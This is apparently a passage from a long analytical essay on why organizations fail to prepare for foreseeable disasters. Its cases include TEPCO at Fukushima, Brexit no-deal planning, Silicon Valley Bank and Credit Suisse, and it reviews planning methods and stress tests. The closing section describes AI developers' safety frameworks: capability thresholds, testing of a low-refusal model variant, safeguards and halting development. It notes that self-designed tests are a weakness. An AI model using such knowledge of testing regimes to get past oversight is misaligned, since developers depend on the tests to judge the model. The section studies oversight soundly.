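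One way to check whether a plan is usable or exists only on paper is to call the phone numbers in it. A better test is an unannounced drill with the real equipment, which would have exposed the state of Alyeska's barge. The IAEA recommends that nuclear plants practice for severe accidents with the equipment they would actually use. Someone also has to act on the results. TEPCO admitted that it had held training "just as a formality" and had not made the improvements that its exercises showed it needed.

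Planners can also ask whether the disaster would disable their plan. Japan had an emergency center for Fukushima Daiichi 5 kilometers from the plant. The earthquake and tsunami made the center difficult to open, and rising radiation forced the staff to leave within days. The government had meant to base its evacuation orders on a computer model of radiation doses, but the plant had lost the power needed to send the model data.

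Finally, a plan needs to give someone on site the authority to act, so that it doesn't depend on that person disobeying an order. On the second day of the accident, a senior TEPCO figure in Tokyo told the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop pumping seawater into a melting reactor because the prime minister had not approved it. Yoshida disobeyed and kept pumping.

### The objection from hindsight

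Investigators know how events turned out and are usually looking for someone to blame. A large company receives many warnings, and after a disaster the one that came true seems to have stood out all along.

TEPCO's former executives have a serious defense. The company described its 2008 figures as trial calculations done "as a reference". The IAEA notes that Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima was credible. The 2008 calculation assumed a much smaller earthquake, so its close match with the real wave was partly luck. Japanese courts acquitted former executive Muto of criminal negligence, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2025. The same year, the Tokyo High Court overturned an order that he and three other former executives pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen. Some of the engineers' testimony also came a decade after the events, when it was clear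 that they had been right.

The best answer is that another company protected its plant before the accident. The Japan Atomic Power Company ran the Tokai Daini plant, farther down the same coast. In July 2008, TEPCO's specialists told Japan Atomic Power that they were preparing to take the higher tsunami estimates into account. Between December 2008 and September 2009, Japan Atomic Power fitted waterproof doors and other barriers at Tokai Daini for 33 million yen, or roughly $350,000, according to Okuyama. TEPCO's own staff had listed better waterproofing among the measures to consider in a document they prepared for a February 2008 meeting with the company's president.

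TEPCO's own estimates in 2008 also justified doing something. They put the chance of a wave above 10 meters at once in tens of thousands of years, and by the usual standard, designers could ignore only events rarer than once in a million years. In 2016, the Japanese government estimated the cost of the accident at 21.5 trillion yen. If the chance was one in 50,000 each year, the expected loss was 430 million yen a year, thirteen times the whole cost of the work at Tokai Daini. Fukushima Daiichi was a larger plant and would have cost more to protect, and nobody in 2008 knew what an accident would cost. But waterproofing would have been well worth the money even if this expected loss were several times too high. The case for a seawall costing tens of billions of yen is much less clear.

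Some of the other evidence does not depend on hindsight. Anyone reading BP's plan before the spill could have noticed the walruses in it. Healy and Malhotra studied spending and votes across the country rather than selecting cases of failure.

But the objection does expose a gap in the evidence, because investigators write long reports about organizations that fail and seldom about those that prepare well or ignore a warning that comes to nothing. Nobody knows how many warnings TEPCO was right to set aside. Bad incentives make neglect more likely, but they leave people some choice. The Japan Atomic Power Company had the same regulator and nervous public as TEPCO, and it still bought the watertight doors. It may have helped that a company can waterproof a building quietly, while building a new seawall would have shown everyone nearby that the old defenses were too low.

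## The view that leaving some scenarios unprepared is reasonable

No organization can prepare for everything. Every plan costs money and takes time, and most of the dangers planners worry about never happen. Someone defending TEPCO or Cameron's ministers could say that leaders have to go without plans for most dangers, and that nobody remembers the many times this was the right choice.

The British government's national risk assessment lists about 120 serious risks, according to the National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021). The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which coordinates planning for them, had 94 full-time staff in March 2019, fewer than one per risk, though other departments do much of the work. The secretariat told the auditors that the government does not keep a plan for every emergency on the list. It weighs the cost of each extra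 measure, and it worries that a detailed government plan could discourage businesses from protecting themselves, for example by buying insurance.

Keeping money available may also be more useful than making another plan. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's fiscal watchdog, argued in 2021 that room to borrow may be a government's most valuable protection, because nobody can foresee every crisis. A government can spend borrowed money on any disaster, while a specific preparation such as flood doors helps with only one kind.

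### When preparing is worth the cost

The earlier sums for Lehman's mortgages and TEPCO's waterproofing followed the usual rule, which is to prepare if

p × L > C

Here *p* is the probability that the bad condition arises, *L* is the loss that preparing would avoid, and *C* is the cost of preparing, including the value of the other work that staff have to drop. *L* is usually smaller than the total damage, because people can improvise once the trouble starts. Hammond made an argument of this kind when he said that leaving the EU would take years, since a plan made in advance saves less when there is plenty of time to react.

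Suppose a company worth £100 million could pay £2 million a year to keep a second supplier ready. Losing its main supplier would cost it £60 million, and the second supplier would prevent the whole loss. Paying is worthwhile if the chance of losing the main supplier is above 3.3% a year. At 3%, the expected saving is £1.8 million a year, which is less than the second supplier costs, so the company should not pay for one.

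Now suppose that one adviser puts the chance at 1% and another at 10%. The owner can decide without finding out who is right. If she trusts them equally, her own estimate is 5.5%, the expected saving is £3.3 million, and she should pay. Doing nothing would be justified only if she put about three-quarters of her trust in the adviser who said 1%. So a dispute about the odds is not in itself a reason to wait, though people often treat it as one.

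The rule also counts every pound of loss equally, which is reasonable only if the company can recover. An owner who thinks losing half her wealth is equally bad however much she has will pay more to avoid losses that would leave her with very little. Economists model this attitude with the logarithm of wealth. In each row below, the expected loss is the same.

| Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss | Most she should pay to prevent it |
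|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | £10 million | £1.8 million | £1.88 million |
| 3% | £60 million | £1.8 million | £2.71 million |
| 2% | £90 million | £1.8 million | £4.50 million |

At a price of £2 million, she should ignore the first danger and pay to prevent the other two. As the loss approaches everything she has, the most she should pay rises far above the expected loss.

### Preparing to leave the EU without a deal

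The British government, which had not planned for a Leave vote, later spent heavily on a scenario that never happened. Departments prepared intensively for a possible exit from the EU without an agreement in March 2019 and for another in October 2019, but Britain left with an agreement on 31 January 2020.

Departments spent at least £4.4 billion on preparing to leave the EU, according to the National Audit Office's *The cost of EU Exit preparations* (2020), and more than 22,000 people were working on it at the peak. The total covers more than preparing for no deal, but most departments could not separate that work from preparations they needed in any case, such as a database of import tariffs and laws to replace EU law. The Treasury set aside £2 billion for no deal alone, and departments received about £1.2 billion of it.

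By March 2020, departments had reported £92 million of losses to Parliament, and the auditors expected to look for more in later accounts. Of this, £50 million had gone to ferry companies, £33 million to Eurotunnel, and most of the rest to a special route for urgent medical supplies. The National Audit Office did not judge value for money, but it pointed out that spending on a scenario that doesn't happen isn't necessarily a waste.

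As a rough guide, the rule implies that a 20% chance of no deal would have justified spending £1.2 billion on preparation if the preparation would have prevented more than £6 billion of damage, or about 0.3% of a year's national output. That seems quite plausible for a sudden disruption of trade with Britain's largest trading partner, though nobody can now check it.

Some of the work proved useful within weeks, when Covid-19 arrived. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that it had made Britain "match fit" for the pandemic, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra people whom it could redeploy. Dowden had reason to defend the program, but the inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) also records evidence that officials had built up stocks of critical medicines and learned a good deal about supply chains. Some departments reopened operation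 centers they had set up for leaving the EU.

The same work had also taken people away from preparing for a pandemic. In March 2019, 56 of the secretariat's 94 staff were working on no deal. Officials postponed a pandemic exercise planned for 2019–20. According to the BBC's *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic*, officials slowed, paused or stopped almost 20 strands of pandemic work at the Department of Health, including plans to prepare care homes.

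Britain's pandemic work was already badly behind, so its preparations for a no-deal Brexit don't fully explain why it was unready for Covid-19. A large 2016 exercise, Cygnus, had found that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic. In June 2020, 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons were still incomplete, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that officials would have missed their deadline even without the no-deal work. Still, the skeptic is right that preparing for one scenario can mean neglecting another, and that this neglect doesn't appear in any budget.

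### Giving up the retreat

Some leaders refuse to make a fallback plan because they think having one would make failure more likely. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he showed that a bargainer can gain by giving up options.

Suppose an army is defending a riverbank with a bridge behind it. If the enemy attacks, the defenders lose 5 by retreating across the bridge and 8 by fighting. The attackers gain 5 if the defenders retreat and lose 3 if they fight. Attackers who can see the bridge will expect a retreat, so they attack. If the defenders burn the bridge, the attackers expect a fight and stay away, and the defenders lose nothing. The enemy may attack anyway, but with these numbers burning the bridge is the better choice as long as the chance of that is below 62.5%.

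This works only against an opponent who notices the commitment and can be deterred by it. A tsunami will arrive whether or not a power company has planned for it, and house prices do not depend on one bank's confidence in them. Even in a negotiation, a fallback can help. Theresa May, who succeeded Cameron, maintained that no deal was better than a bad deal, and the EU had more reason to believe her if Britain could cope with leaving without one. Unlike the bridge, which gave the defenders a way to give in, preparing for no deal made it easier for Britain to refuse a bad deal.

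A second version of the argument is that making a backup plan can reduce motivation. In *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*, Shin and Milkman (2016) ran four experiments in which people unscrambled sentences to win a small reward. Some participants first thought about what they would do if they didn't win. In the first experiment, 160 people at an American university could earn an energy bar, and the backup group thought of other ways to find free food on campus. That group unscrambled 4.21 sentences on average, compared with 4.48 for the others.

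Two online experiments offered people the chance to skip a five-minute task and tested other explanations for why those who made backup plans did worse. In one, with 119 people, those who thought of other ways to save five minutes solved 6.67 sentences, compared with 7.23 for people with no extra instructions. A third group only read a list of ways to save five minutes and solved 7.18, so reading the list did little harm. The other experiment, with 368 people, included a group that brainstormed about something else, to test whether the backup planners were simply tired. That group solved 7.12 sentences, compared with 6.80 for the backup planners.

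The largest gap came in the last experiment, in which 134 people could earn an extra dollar. People with a backup plan solved an average of 2.38 sentences, and the others solved 3.32. The backup group also said they wanted the dollar less, which statistically explained part of the gap.

The experiments measured performance and desire, but not effort. The evidence on effort comes from a survey of 120 people at a train station, in which those with a backup plan for a goal reported working less hard toward it. They may have made the plan because they already cared less about the goal or expected to fail. *First evidence for the backup plan paradox* (Napolitano and Freund, 2017) reported five more studies suggesting that investing in a backup plan can make people more likely to need it, but called the support "primarily correlative". Results in this area may also fail to replicate. *Replication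 of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated a well-known experiment on how people use deadlines to bind themselves, and found that changing the deadlines made almost no difference.

Even if the effect is real, it gives an organization little reason to go without a plan. Shin and Milkman expect it only where success depends mainly on effort, and they suggest that a plan made by somebody else may do less harm. A company can have a separate team write its contingency plan while everyone else works on the strategy. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research shows backup plans may keep you from achieving your goal*, Shin suggests considering waiting to make a backup plan until you have done all you can to reach the main goal. That could work for a job applicant, but a power company has to waterproof its generators before a tsunami is on its way.

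Leaders may also worry about what a fallback would reveal. Investors may take it as a sign that the founders doubt their own product, and employees may start looking for other jobs. An AI developer might fear the same reaction to a published plan for slowing down. This harm is real and belongs in *C*, but its size depends on what people expect. A fallback reveals very little when everyone in the same position has one. Nobody takes the civil service's preparations for a change of government as a prediction that the government will lose. The Bank of England even publicized its emergency lending in 2016 to calm the markets.

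### Judging decisions by their results

Even a sound policy of ignoring a danger can look negligent, because investigators mostly study failures. Suppose 1,000 companies each ignore a danger that has a 1% chance of happening. Preparing would cost each company £1 million and prevent a £50 million loss if the danger occurred. About ten companies lose £500 million in total, while the 1,000 companies together save £1 billion by not preparing. Ignoring the danger was the right policy, yet investigators looking at any of the ten losses would find that the company could have avoided it by spending £1 million.

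If each loss were £200 million, the ten disasters would cost £2 billion and the policy would be wrong, but the ten investigations would read much the same. Disaster reports alone therefore can't show whether organizations in general prepare too little. It is just as unfair to judge Britain's no-deal preparations by the fact that it got a deal.

A fair test would start by listing every scenario an organization did not prepare for, before anyone knew which would happen. It would record the odds, the likely loss and the cost of preparing, as estimated at the time, and then track every scenario, including those that never happened. If officials gave each of 120 risks a 1% chance per year, about 12 should happen in ten years. If 30 did, the officials were probably too optimistic.

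Britain's risk assessment provides part of such a list, but it contains only the dangers that officials thought to include. It covered new infectious diseases, for example, but in the public version from 2017 officials expected at most about 100 deaths from one. A test based on that list would count such diseases as a danger officials had considered, even though they had left out the kind that spreads like Covid-19.

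### Where the argument fails

An organization can defend leaving a scenario unprepared on cost-benefit grounds only if it has weighed the costs and benefits. The National Audit Office found no evidence that, before Covid-19, the government had agreed how much risk from a pandemic it was willing to accept. Ministers might have looked at the figures and decided that mass testing was too expensive to prepare, but nobody seems to have asked them to make that decision.

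The defense is also weak when preparing takes little effort. In 2016, the Department of Health had a project to study how East Asian countries quarantined people. It put the project on hold in what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise", and the project was still on hold in 2020. The study would have taken little more than a few people's time. Limited resources are a poor reason to put off a study like that, even if they are a good reason not to build quarantine centers for thousands of people.

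The case for leaving some scenarios unprepared is also weak when losses cannot be recovered, as the British government's own figures from before the pandemic show. Its 2011 influenza strategy assumed that half the population might fall ill and that up to 2.5% of those would die, which is up to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. At that upper limit, if the chance of such a pandemic was 1% a year, the expected toll was about 8,400 deaths a year. Measures that prevented a tenth of them would have saved about 840 lives a year on average. British officials value preventing a death on the roads at roughly £2 million, and at that rate the measures would have been worth up to £1.7 billion a year.

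Britain had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19 by the end of 2023, according to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. A government that can borrow can pay wages during a lockdown and build a testing system in a hurry, as Britain's did, but borrowing can't reverse the deaths that occur while it builds that system.

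## Whether planning methods and outside rules correct the failure

The three explanations make different predictions about which remedies will work. If planners misjudge the odds, getting them to think harder about failure should lead them to prepare. If their organizations discourage preparing, thinking harder will achieve little until managers' incentives change. If most neglect is reasonable, planners who examine an assumption closely will usually leave their plans as they are. Researchers have tested few of the remedies properly, but the existing evidence helps to decide between the explanations.

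### Checking a plan's assumptions

In the late 1980s, the US Army's long-range planners were extending current trends up to 30 years ahead and planning for the world that resulted. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, thought this was a poor way to plan in uncertain times and developed a method that starts from the plan itself. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out its five steps:

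1. List the assumptions. Few organizations write theirs down, so planners have to dig them out of documents and interviews.
2. Find the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event within the planning period would make it false.
3. Set signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption getting weaker or stronger.
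4. Choose shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true.
5. Choose hedging actions, by imagining that the assumption has failed and working out what the organization would then wish it had done.

A signpost is a looser idea than a trigger, because it only warns planners to look again.

Dewar and colleagues take one of their examples from Peter Schwartz, who ran the scenario team at the oil company Shell in the early 1980s. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract gas from the Troll field, off Norway. The project made sense only if gas prices stayed high. Western European countries had informally agreed to buy no more than 35% of their gas from the Soviet Union, but if relations improved, they might drop the limit and let in cheap Soviet gas. Shell's planners therefore watched for reformers rising in Moscow, and their list included Mikhail Gorbachev. Shell could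 do little to shape Soviet politics, so it hedged by working to cut the cost of the platform and by not paying high prices for new oil fields and rival companies. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half what they had cost six months earlier.

Few organizations have the resources to take every action the method suggests. To decide which actions can wait, Dewar and colleagues compare how much warning planners can expect with how long each action would take. Suppose a factory depends on one power line, and a backup generator takes 18 months to arrive. If the line can be shut down only after three years' notice, the factory's managers can wait for the notice before ordering the generator. If a storm could bring the line down overnight, they have to order it now or accept the risk.

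The method should help planners who misjudge the odds, because they need only agree that an assumption could fail. Dewar and colleagues warn against shortening the list too early, since unlikely failures happen. For example, the Army had assumed for decades it would keep a large force in Europe. Planners could imagine several ways for that to end, and the disappearance of the Soviet threat would not have seemed the most plausible.

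The evidence that the method works comes almost entirely from the people who developed it. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing in the short term can "prove" a planning method, and they propose judging it by whether its users are satisfied. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), describes a manufacturing company whose plans appeared to assume that the economic boom of the 1990s would continue. When consultants pointed this out in late 2000, the head of planning was surprised and agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished doing so. The consultants had usefully identified an assumption that the plans depended on and the company's own planners had missed, but nobody knows whether the company would have spent any money preparing for a downturn.

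### Shell's scenarios

Scenario planners write several stories about how the world might change and test their strategy against each one. Shell made the practice famous by foreseeing the oil shock of 1973, though people who know the company well disagree about how much the scenarios helped it prepare.

In 1971 Pierre Wack's team gave Shell's managers four scenarios built around obvious uncertainties, such as economic growth and the taxes that oil-producing countries would charge. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that the managers found nothing in them to act on. His team then studied what each producing country would want. Saudi Arabia could not usefully spend the extra money from much higher production, and Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, so both countries had good reason to pump less and charge more.

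In 1972 the planners instead worked out what would have to happen for oil to stay plentiful, as most managers expected. They called this the "three miracles" scenario. First, explorers would have to find enough oil in every promising region at once, although Shell's staff put the chance at only 30% for each region. (With four regions and independent odds, the chance of succeeding in all of them would be below 1%.) Second, the producing countries would have to run down their reserves to suit their customers. Third, with no spare capacity anywhere, there could be no wars, accidents or sudden rises in demand.

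The scenarios impressed Shell's top managers, but Wack estimated that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centers acted on them. In 1973 his team added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too soon. Anyone who defends not preparing should want to see that comparison of costs. Managers who still had doubts lost them in October, when Arab producers cut off supplies.

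Other accounts of Shell's scenario planning are less favorable. Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, points out in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that the highest oil price in the scenarios of January 1973 was $6.15 a barrel. When he joined, the official price of Saudi oil was above $11. The scenario work also encouraged Shell to buy half of a nuclear reactor business in 1973, an expensive mistake that it got out of in 1981. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that Shell ignored its first scenarios because a small group in London had produced them without involving enough senior managers.

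*Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) reports that the scenario team has come close to being shut down at least three times and that top management largely ignored its work in the 1980s. That neglect is hard to reconcile with Schwartz's story about the Troll platform, from the same decade. Wilkinson and Kupers also cite a survey of 77 large companies that found such work adds value, but people who run a planning exercise are not the best judges of whether it helped.

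### The future that nobody wrote down

Companies that have never tried scenario planning still rely on a scenario. In *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution*, Lang and Ramírez (2024) argue that most strategies contain a "ghost scenario", a single view of the future that nobody has stated or questioned. For example, engineers designed Britain's railway tracks for air temperatures of up to 27°C, on the unstated assumption that the climate would stay as it was. In July 2022 the temperature passed 40°C for the first time on record, the rails reached 62°C and bent, and operators had to cancel trains. Lang and Ramírez add that common planning exercises have the same flaw, because a company that lists its strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats usually lists the ones it has now.

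They recommend comparing the ghost scenario with a few alternatives. Their evidence is their own experience running such exercises, including one for the insurer AXA. AXA's executives had assumed that investors and regulators would keep wanting roughly the same environmental and social commitments. After the exercise, they began preparing strategies in case that changed.

Leaders may reject a scenario that their strategy assumes away even after planners show it to them. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, which runs American human spaceflight. In 2005 a new director asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team wrote scenarios in which private companies and other countries were serious players in space. Many of the center's leaders thought commercial human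 spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which reinforced the center's traditional assumptions. In 2020 a private company, SpaceX, began flying NASA's astronauts to the space station. The discussions started by the rejected scenarios did later lead the center into partnerships with industry.

Some scenarios never reach leaders. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe managers at an American transportation company who had written scenarios about electric trucks but were reluctant to present them to top executives. One engineer explained that they were trained to argue from data and that the scenarios might come across as fiction.

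Scenarios can also mislead the people who take them seriously. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts who broke possible futures down into more detailed stories gave those stories probabilities that added up to well over 100%. Each story seemed more likely once they had imagined how it could happen. Added detail should make a story seem less likely. If a story has four steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has a 41% chance. The open-minded experts, who were otherwise the better forecasters, were the most susceptible to this error.

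Tetlock's finding is less worrying for a planner who has been treating a danger as impossible, since some inflation might bring the estimate closer to the truth. But a team can finish a scenario exercise more willing to prepare and no better at choosing what to prepare for. Shell's planners deliberately assigned no probabilities to their scenarios. This avoided the error but left managers without one of the numbers they needed to decide how much to spend.

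### The premortem

The premortem is quicker and cheaper, and researchers have at least run experiments on it. A team leader asks everyone to imagine that the project has failed badly. Each person independently writes down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading them out, starting with the project manager. The psychologist Gary Klein designed the exercise partly because, as he wrote in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), too many people are reluctant to voice doubts while a project is being planned. In a premortem, everyone is asked to find faults, so nobody looks disloyal for doing it.

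The premortem's best-known statistic is a misquotation. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify" the reasons for it by 30%. *The premortem*, a short review of the research, corrects this. In the experiment Klein cited, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen, but nobody checked whether the reasons were good.

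Later experiments measured how premortems affect confidence in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 influenza, using one of five procedures. The premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's pros and cons, or its cons alone. The students then proposed improvements, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, tested the technique on 53 students considering a response to a computer security breach. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task, a large difference of 0.81 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 43 students, working in groups made no detectable difference.

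Lowering confidence in a plan is an improvement only if that confidence was too high. The students in these experiments had no boss to offend, so the experiments could not test whether the premortem makes it safer to disagree.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) ran a more demanding test, also described in *The premortem*, with 101 experienced program managers and engineers. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. Judges who did not know which technique each team had used found that premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did. The premortem teams were also more likely to find the risks that the original planners had missed, and they suggested better changes to the plan.

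Those teams risked nothing by suggesting changes, because the torpedo was not their own project. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that were spending a year making video games. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons their game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent it. One of the main dangers they saw was that their games were too complicated, yet surprisingly few teams simplified them. That fits what Newby-Clark and colleagues found about students' forecasts.

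Organizations that use the premortem tend to like it. EFCOG, an association of contractors that work at US Energy Department sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years at one nuclear site and concluded that they had greatly improved the search for risks. But finding more risks is only the first step in preparing for them.

### Stress tests and Silicon Valley Bank

Bank regulators can make banks prepare for a scenario even if the banks' managers think it absurd. In a stress test, the regulator writes a bad scenario, such as a deep recession with a collapse in house prices, and estimates how much each bank would lose. A bank that would be left with too little capital has to raise more or pay out less to its shareholders. Lehman's analysts could write down a 5% chance of a meltdown and carry on, but a bank that fails a stress test has to prepare for one.

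In the first big American stress test, in 2009, regulators found that 10 of the 19 largest banks needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital, and most of them raised it from investors within months. This is good evidence that binding rules change what organizations do, but weaker evidence that the tests make banks safe, because governments have also rescued the economy in later crises.

The requirement to hold capital seems decisive. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of 24 large Australian companies that had to consider climate scenarios but did not have to act on the results. Many treated the work as "box-ticking", and only some could point to a change in their investments or business.

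Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. It had put its customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The bank had set a limit on this risk and had breached it on and off since 2017. According to the Federal Reserve's review of April 2023, the bank's managers lowered the measured risk in April 2022, as rates were rising, by changing their model to assume that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer.

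A simplified example shows why this works. A bank has $100 billion in bonds, $90 billion in deposits and $10 billion in equity, the amount left for its owners after depositors are repaid. The bonds have a duration of four years, so they lose about 4% of their value for each percentage point that rates rise. A two-point rise lowers their value by about $8 billion. But when rates rise, deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to the bank, and this gain is larger the longer depositors are expected to stay.

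| Assumed duration of deposits | Gain on deposits | Loss of equity |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | $6.3 billion | $1.7 billion (17%) |
| 2 years | $3.6 billion | $4.4 billion (44%) |
| None: depositors leave at once | $0 | $8.0 billion (80%) |

Suppose the bank's limit is a loss of 30%. Its managers can get back under the limit without selling any bonds by moving from the second row to the first.

Silicon Valley Bank's customers behaved more like those in the last row. On 9 March they withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day. In 2022 the bank had not tested its ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve, and it did not have the right collateral in place. British banks had put collateral in place with the Bank of England before the 2016 referendum.

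The managers sincerely but wrongly worried more about falling rates than rising ones, and they removed hedges that would have protected the bank. But that misjudgment cannot explain why they responded to a breached risk limit by changing how they measured the risk. The reviewers noted that senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no adjustment for risk.

Outside rules did not save the bank either. After Congress and the Federal Reserve loosened the rules in 2018 and 2019, the bank was not due to take the Federal Reserve's stress test until 2024. The test might well have missed the problem anyway. In the severe scenario for 2022, short-term interest rates stayed near zero and long-term rates fell, as they usually do in a recession. The regulators had not included the rising rates that sank the bank. Supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank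 when it failed, but they were slow to force it to act.

### Credit Suisse

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators also required the biggest banks to have resolution plans, which set out how the authorities could deal with a failing bank without using taxpayers' money. The main tool is the bail-in, which turns some of the bank's debts into shares so its lenders bear the losses. Credit Suisse, one of the world's roughly 30 most important banks, had such a plan, and Swiss and foreign regulators had worked on it for years.

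When Credit Suisse was about to fail in March 2023, the Swiss authorities chose not to use the plan. Over a weekend, they arranged for its rival UBS to buy it for 3 billion francs, with state guarantees and very large emergency loans. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said afterward that following the plan would have been legal but would have done considerable economic damage.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reviewed the case later that year. It concluded that the authorities could have carried out the plan, though it also found unresolved problems, including how American securities law would apply when bondholders became shareholders. If the review is right, the authorities had a usable plan but thought a sale was safer. They may have been correct, and having an alternative probably helped them bargain with UBS. But they still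 improvised a rescue backed by public money, which is what the plan was meant to replace.

### What the remedies reveal about the causes

Misjudged odds are clearly part of the problem. The premortem, which has the best experimental support of the planning methods, helps experienced engineers find more risks, and it would not do so if they already had those risks in mind. Assumption-based planning and scenario planning probably help in some of the same ways, but the evidence for them is mostly testimony from people who practice or teach them.

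But organizations often fail to prepare even after they have seen the danger, so misjudged odds can't be the whole problem. Most of Shell's decision centers carried on as before in 1972, and the game developers kept their complicated games. Some of them may have weighed the danger and reasonably accepted it. A simpler game, for example, might have been a worse one. Silicon Valley Bank can't be defended this way, because its managers had already decided how much risk was acceptable and then changed how they measured it when they exceeded that limit.

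The record therefore best supports the organizational explanation for why organizations that see a danger fail to prepare for it. Of the remedies, stress tests have the clearest effect on what organizations do. In these tests, outsiders choose the scenario and a bad result has consequences for the bank. They work less well when the organization controls the assumptions, a weakness that would matter equally for an AI developer that designs its own safety tests. Outsiders do not protect against a scenario that they have also left out, and so far no remedy has reliably made people use a plan that requires sacrifice when the time comes.

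## The AI developers' case that their safety frameworks already prepare for surprises

AI developers can fairly object to a comparison with TEPCO or Cameron's government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework. In these frameworks, a capability threshold works like a trigger, and its safeguards are a kind of contingency plan.

The developers argue that nobody can design protections for a system that does not exist yet, so it is best to test often, set thresholds and revise the rules. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls this "embracing uncertainty" and treats safety as a science in which the company learns by releasing models step by step.

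Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, explains that early versions listed specific controls for future models and that the company came to find such lists "overly rigid". Anthropic had also promised a full round of tests every three months, which led teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. The company now concedes that it cannot describe in detail which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough. Britain's experience in 2020 gives some support to the case against specifying safeguards too far ahead, because the country had planned in detail for influenza and then faced a different virus.

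### From a dangerous ability to a decision

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first chooses which abilities to track. It currently tracks three: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, an ability must be measurable and must plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

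For each ability, the company sets two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could use laboratory equipment to make a biological weapon without human involvement.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best tools available, as a determined attacker would. They treat the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, since people may later find ways to make the same model perform better. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order slower studies, such as laboratory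 trials.

A model rated High needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. The company might train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor users, or give access only to people it trusts. It also has to protect the model against theft during development. OpenAI plans to start this work as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, then reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

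The developers' best evidence is that this process has worked. Anthropic (2026) says that in October 2024 it described the stronger protections it was building for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. It activated them in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company set out its plans for stronger safeguards and more testing in June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology.

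Both companies prepared before they were certain, whereas TEPCO's managers waited for an answer from a professional society. But the companies' decisions were relatively easy because they could still release their models, even though the new protections cost money and annoyed some legitimate users. A threshold that requires a company to stop would be harder to follow.

### The highest thresholds

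At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it intends to release the model. A model that can break into well-defended systems might break into OpenAI's own. For all three tracked abilities, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

This is the clearest contingency plan in any of the frameworks, though it only calls for stopping to write another plan. In April 2025, OpenAI had no standard for the Critical level and expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. After a model approached it in August 2026, OpenAI announced a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company is also working on rules for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model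 learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that no reinforcement learning run on a frontier model should continue without structured documentation of its safety.

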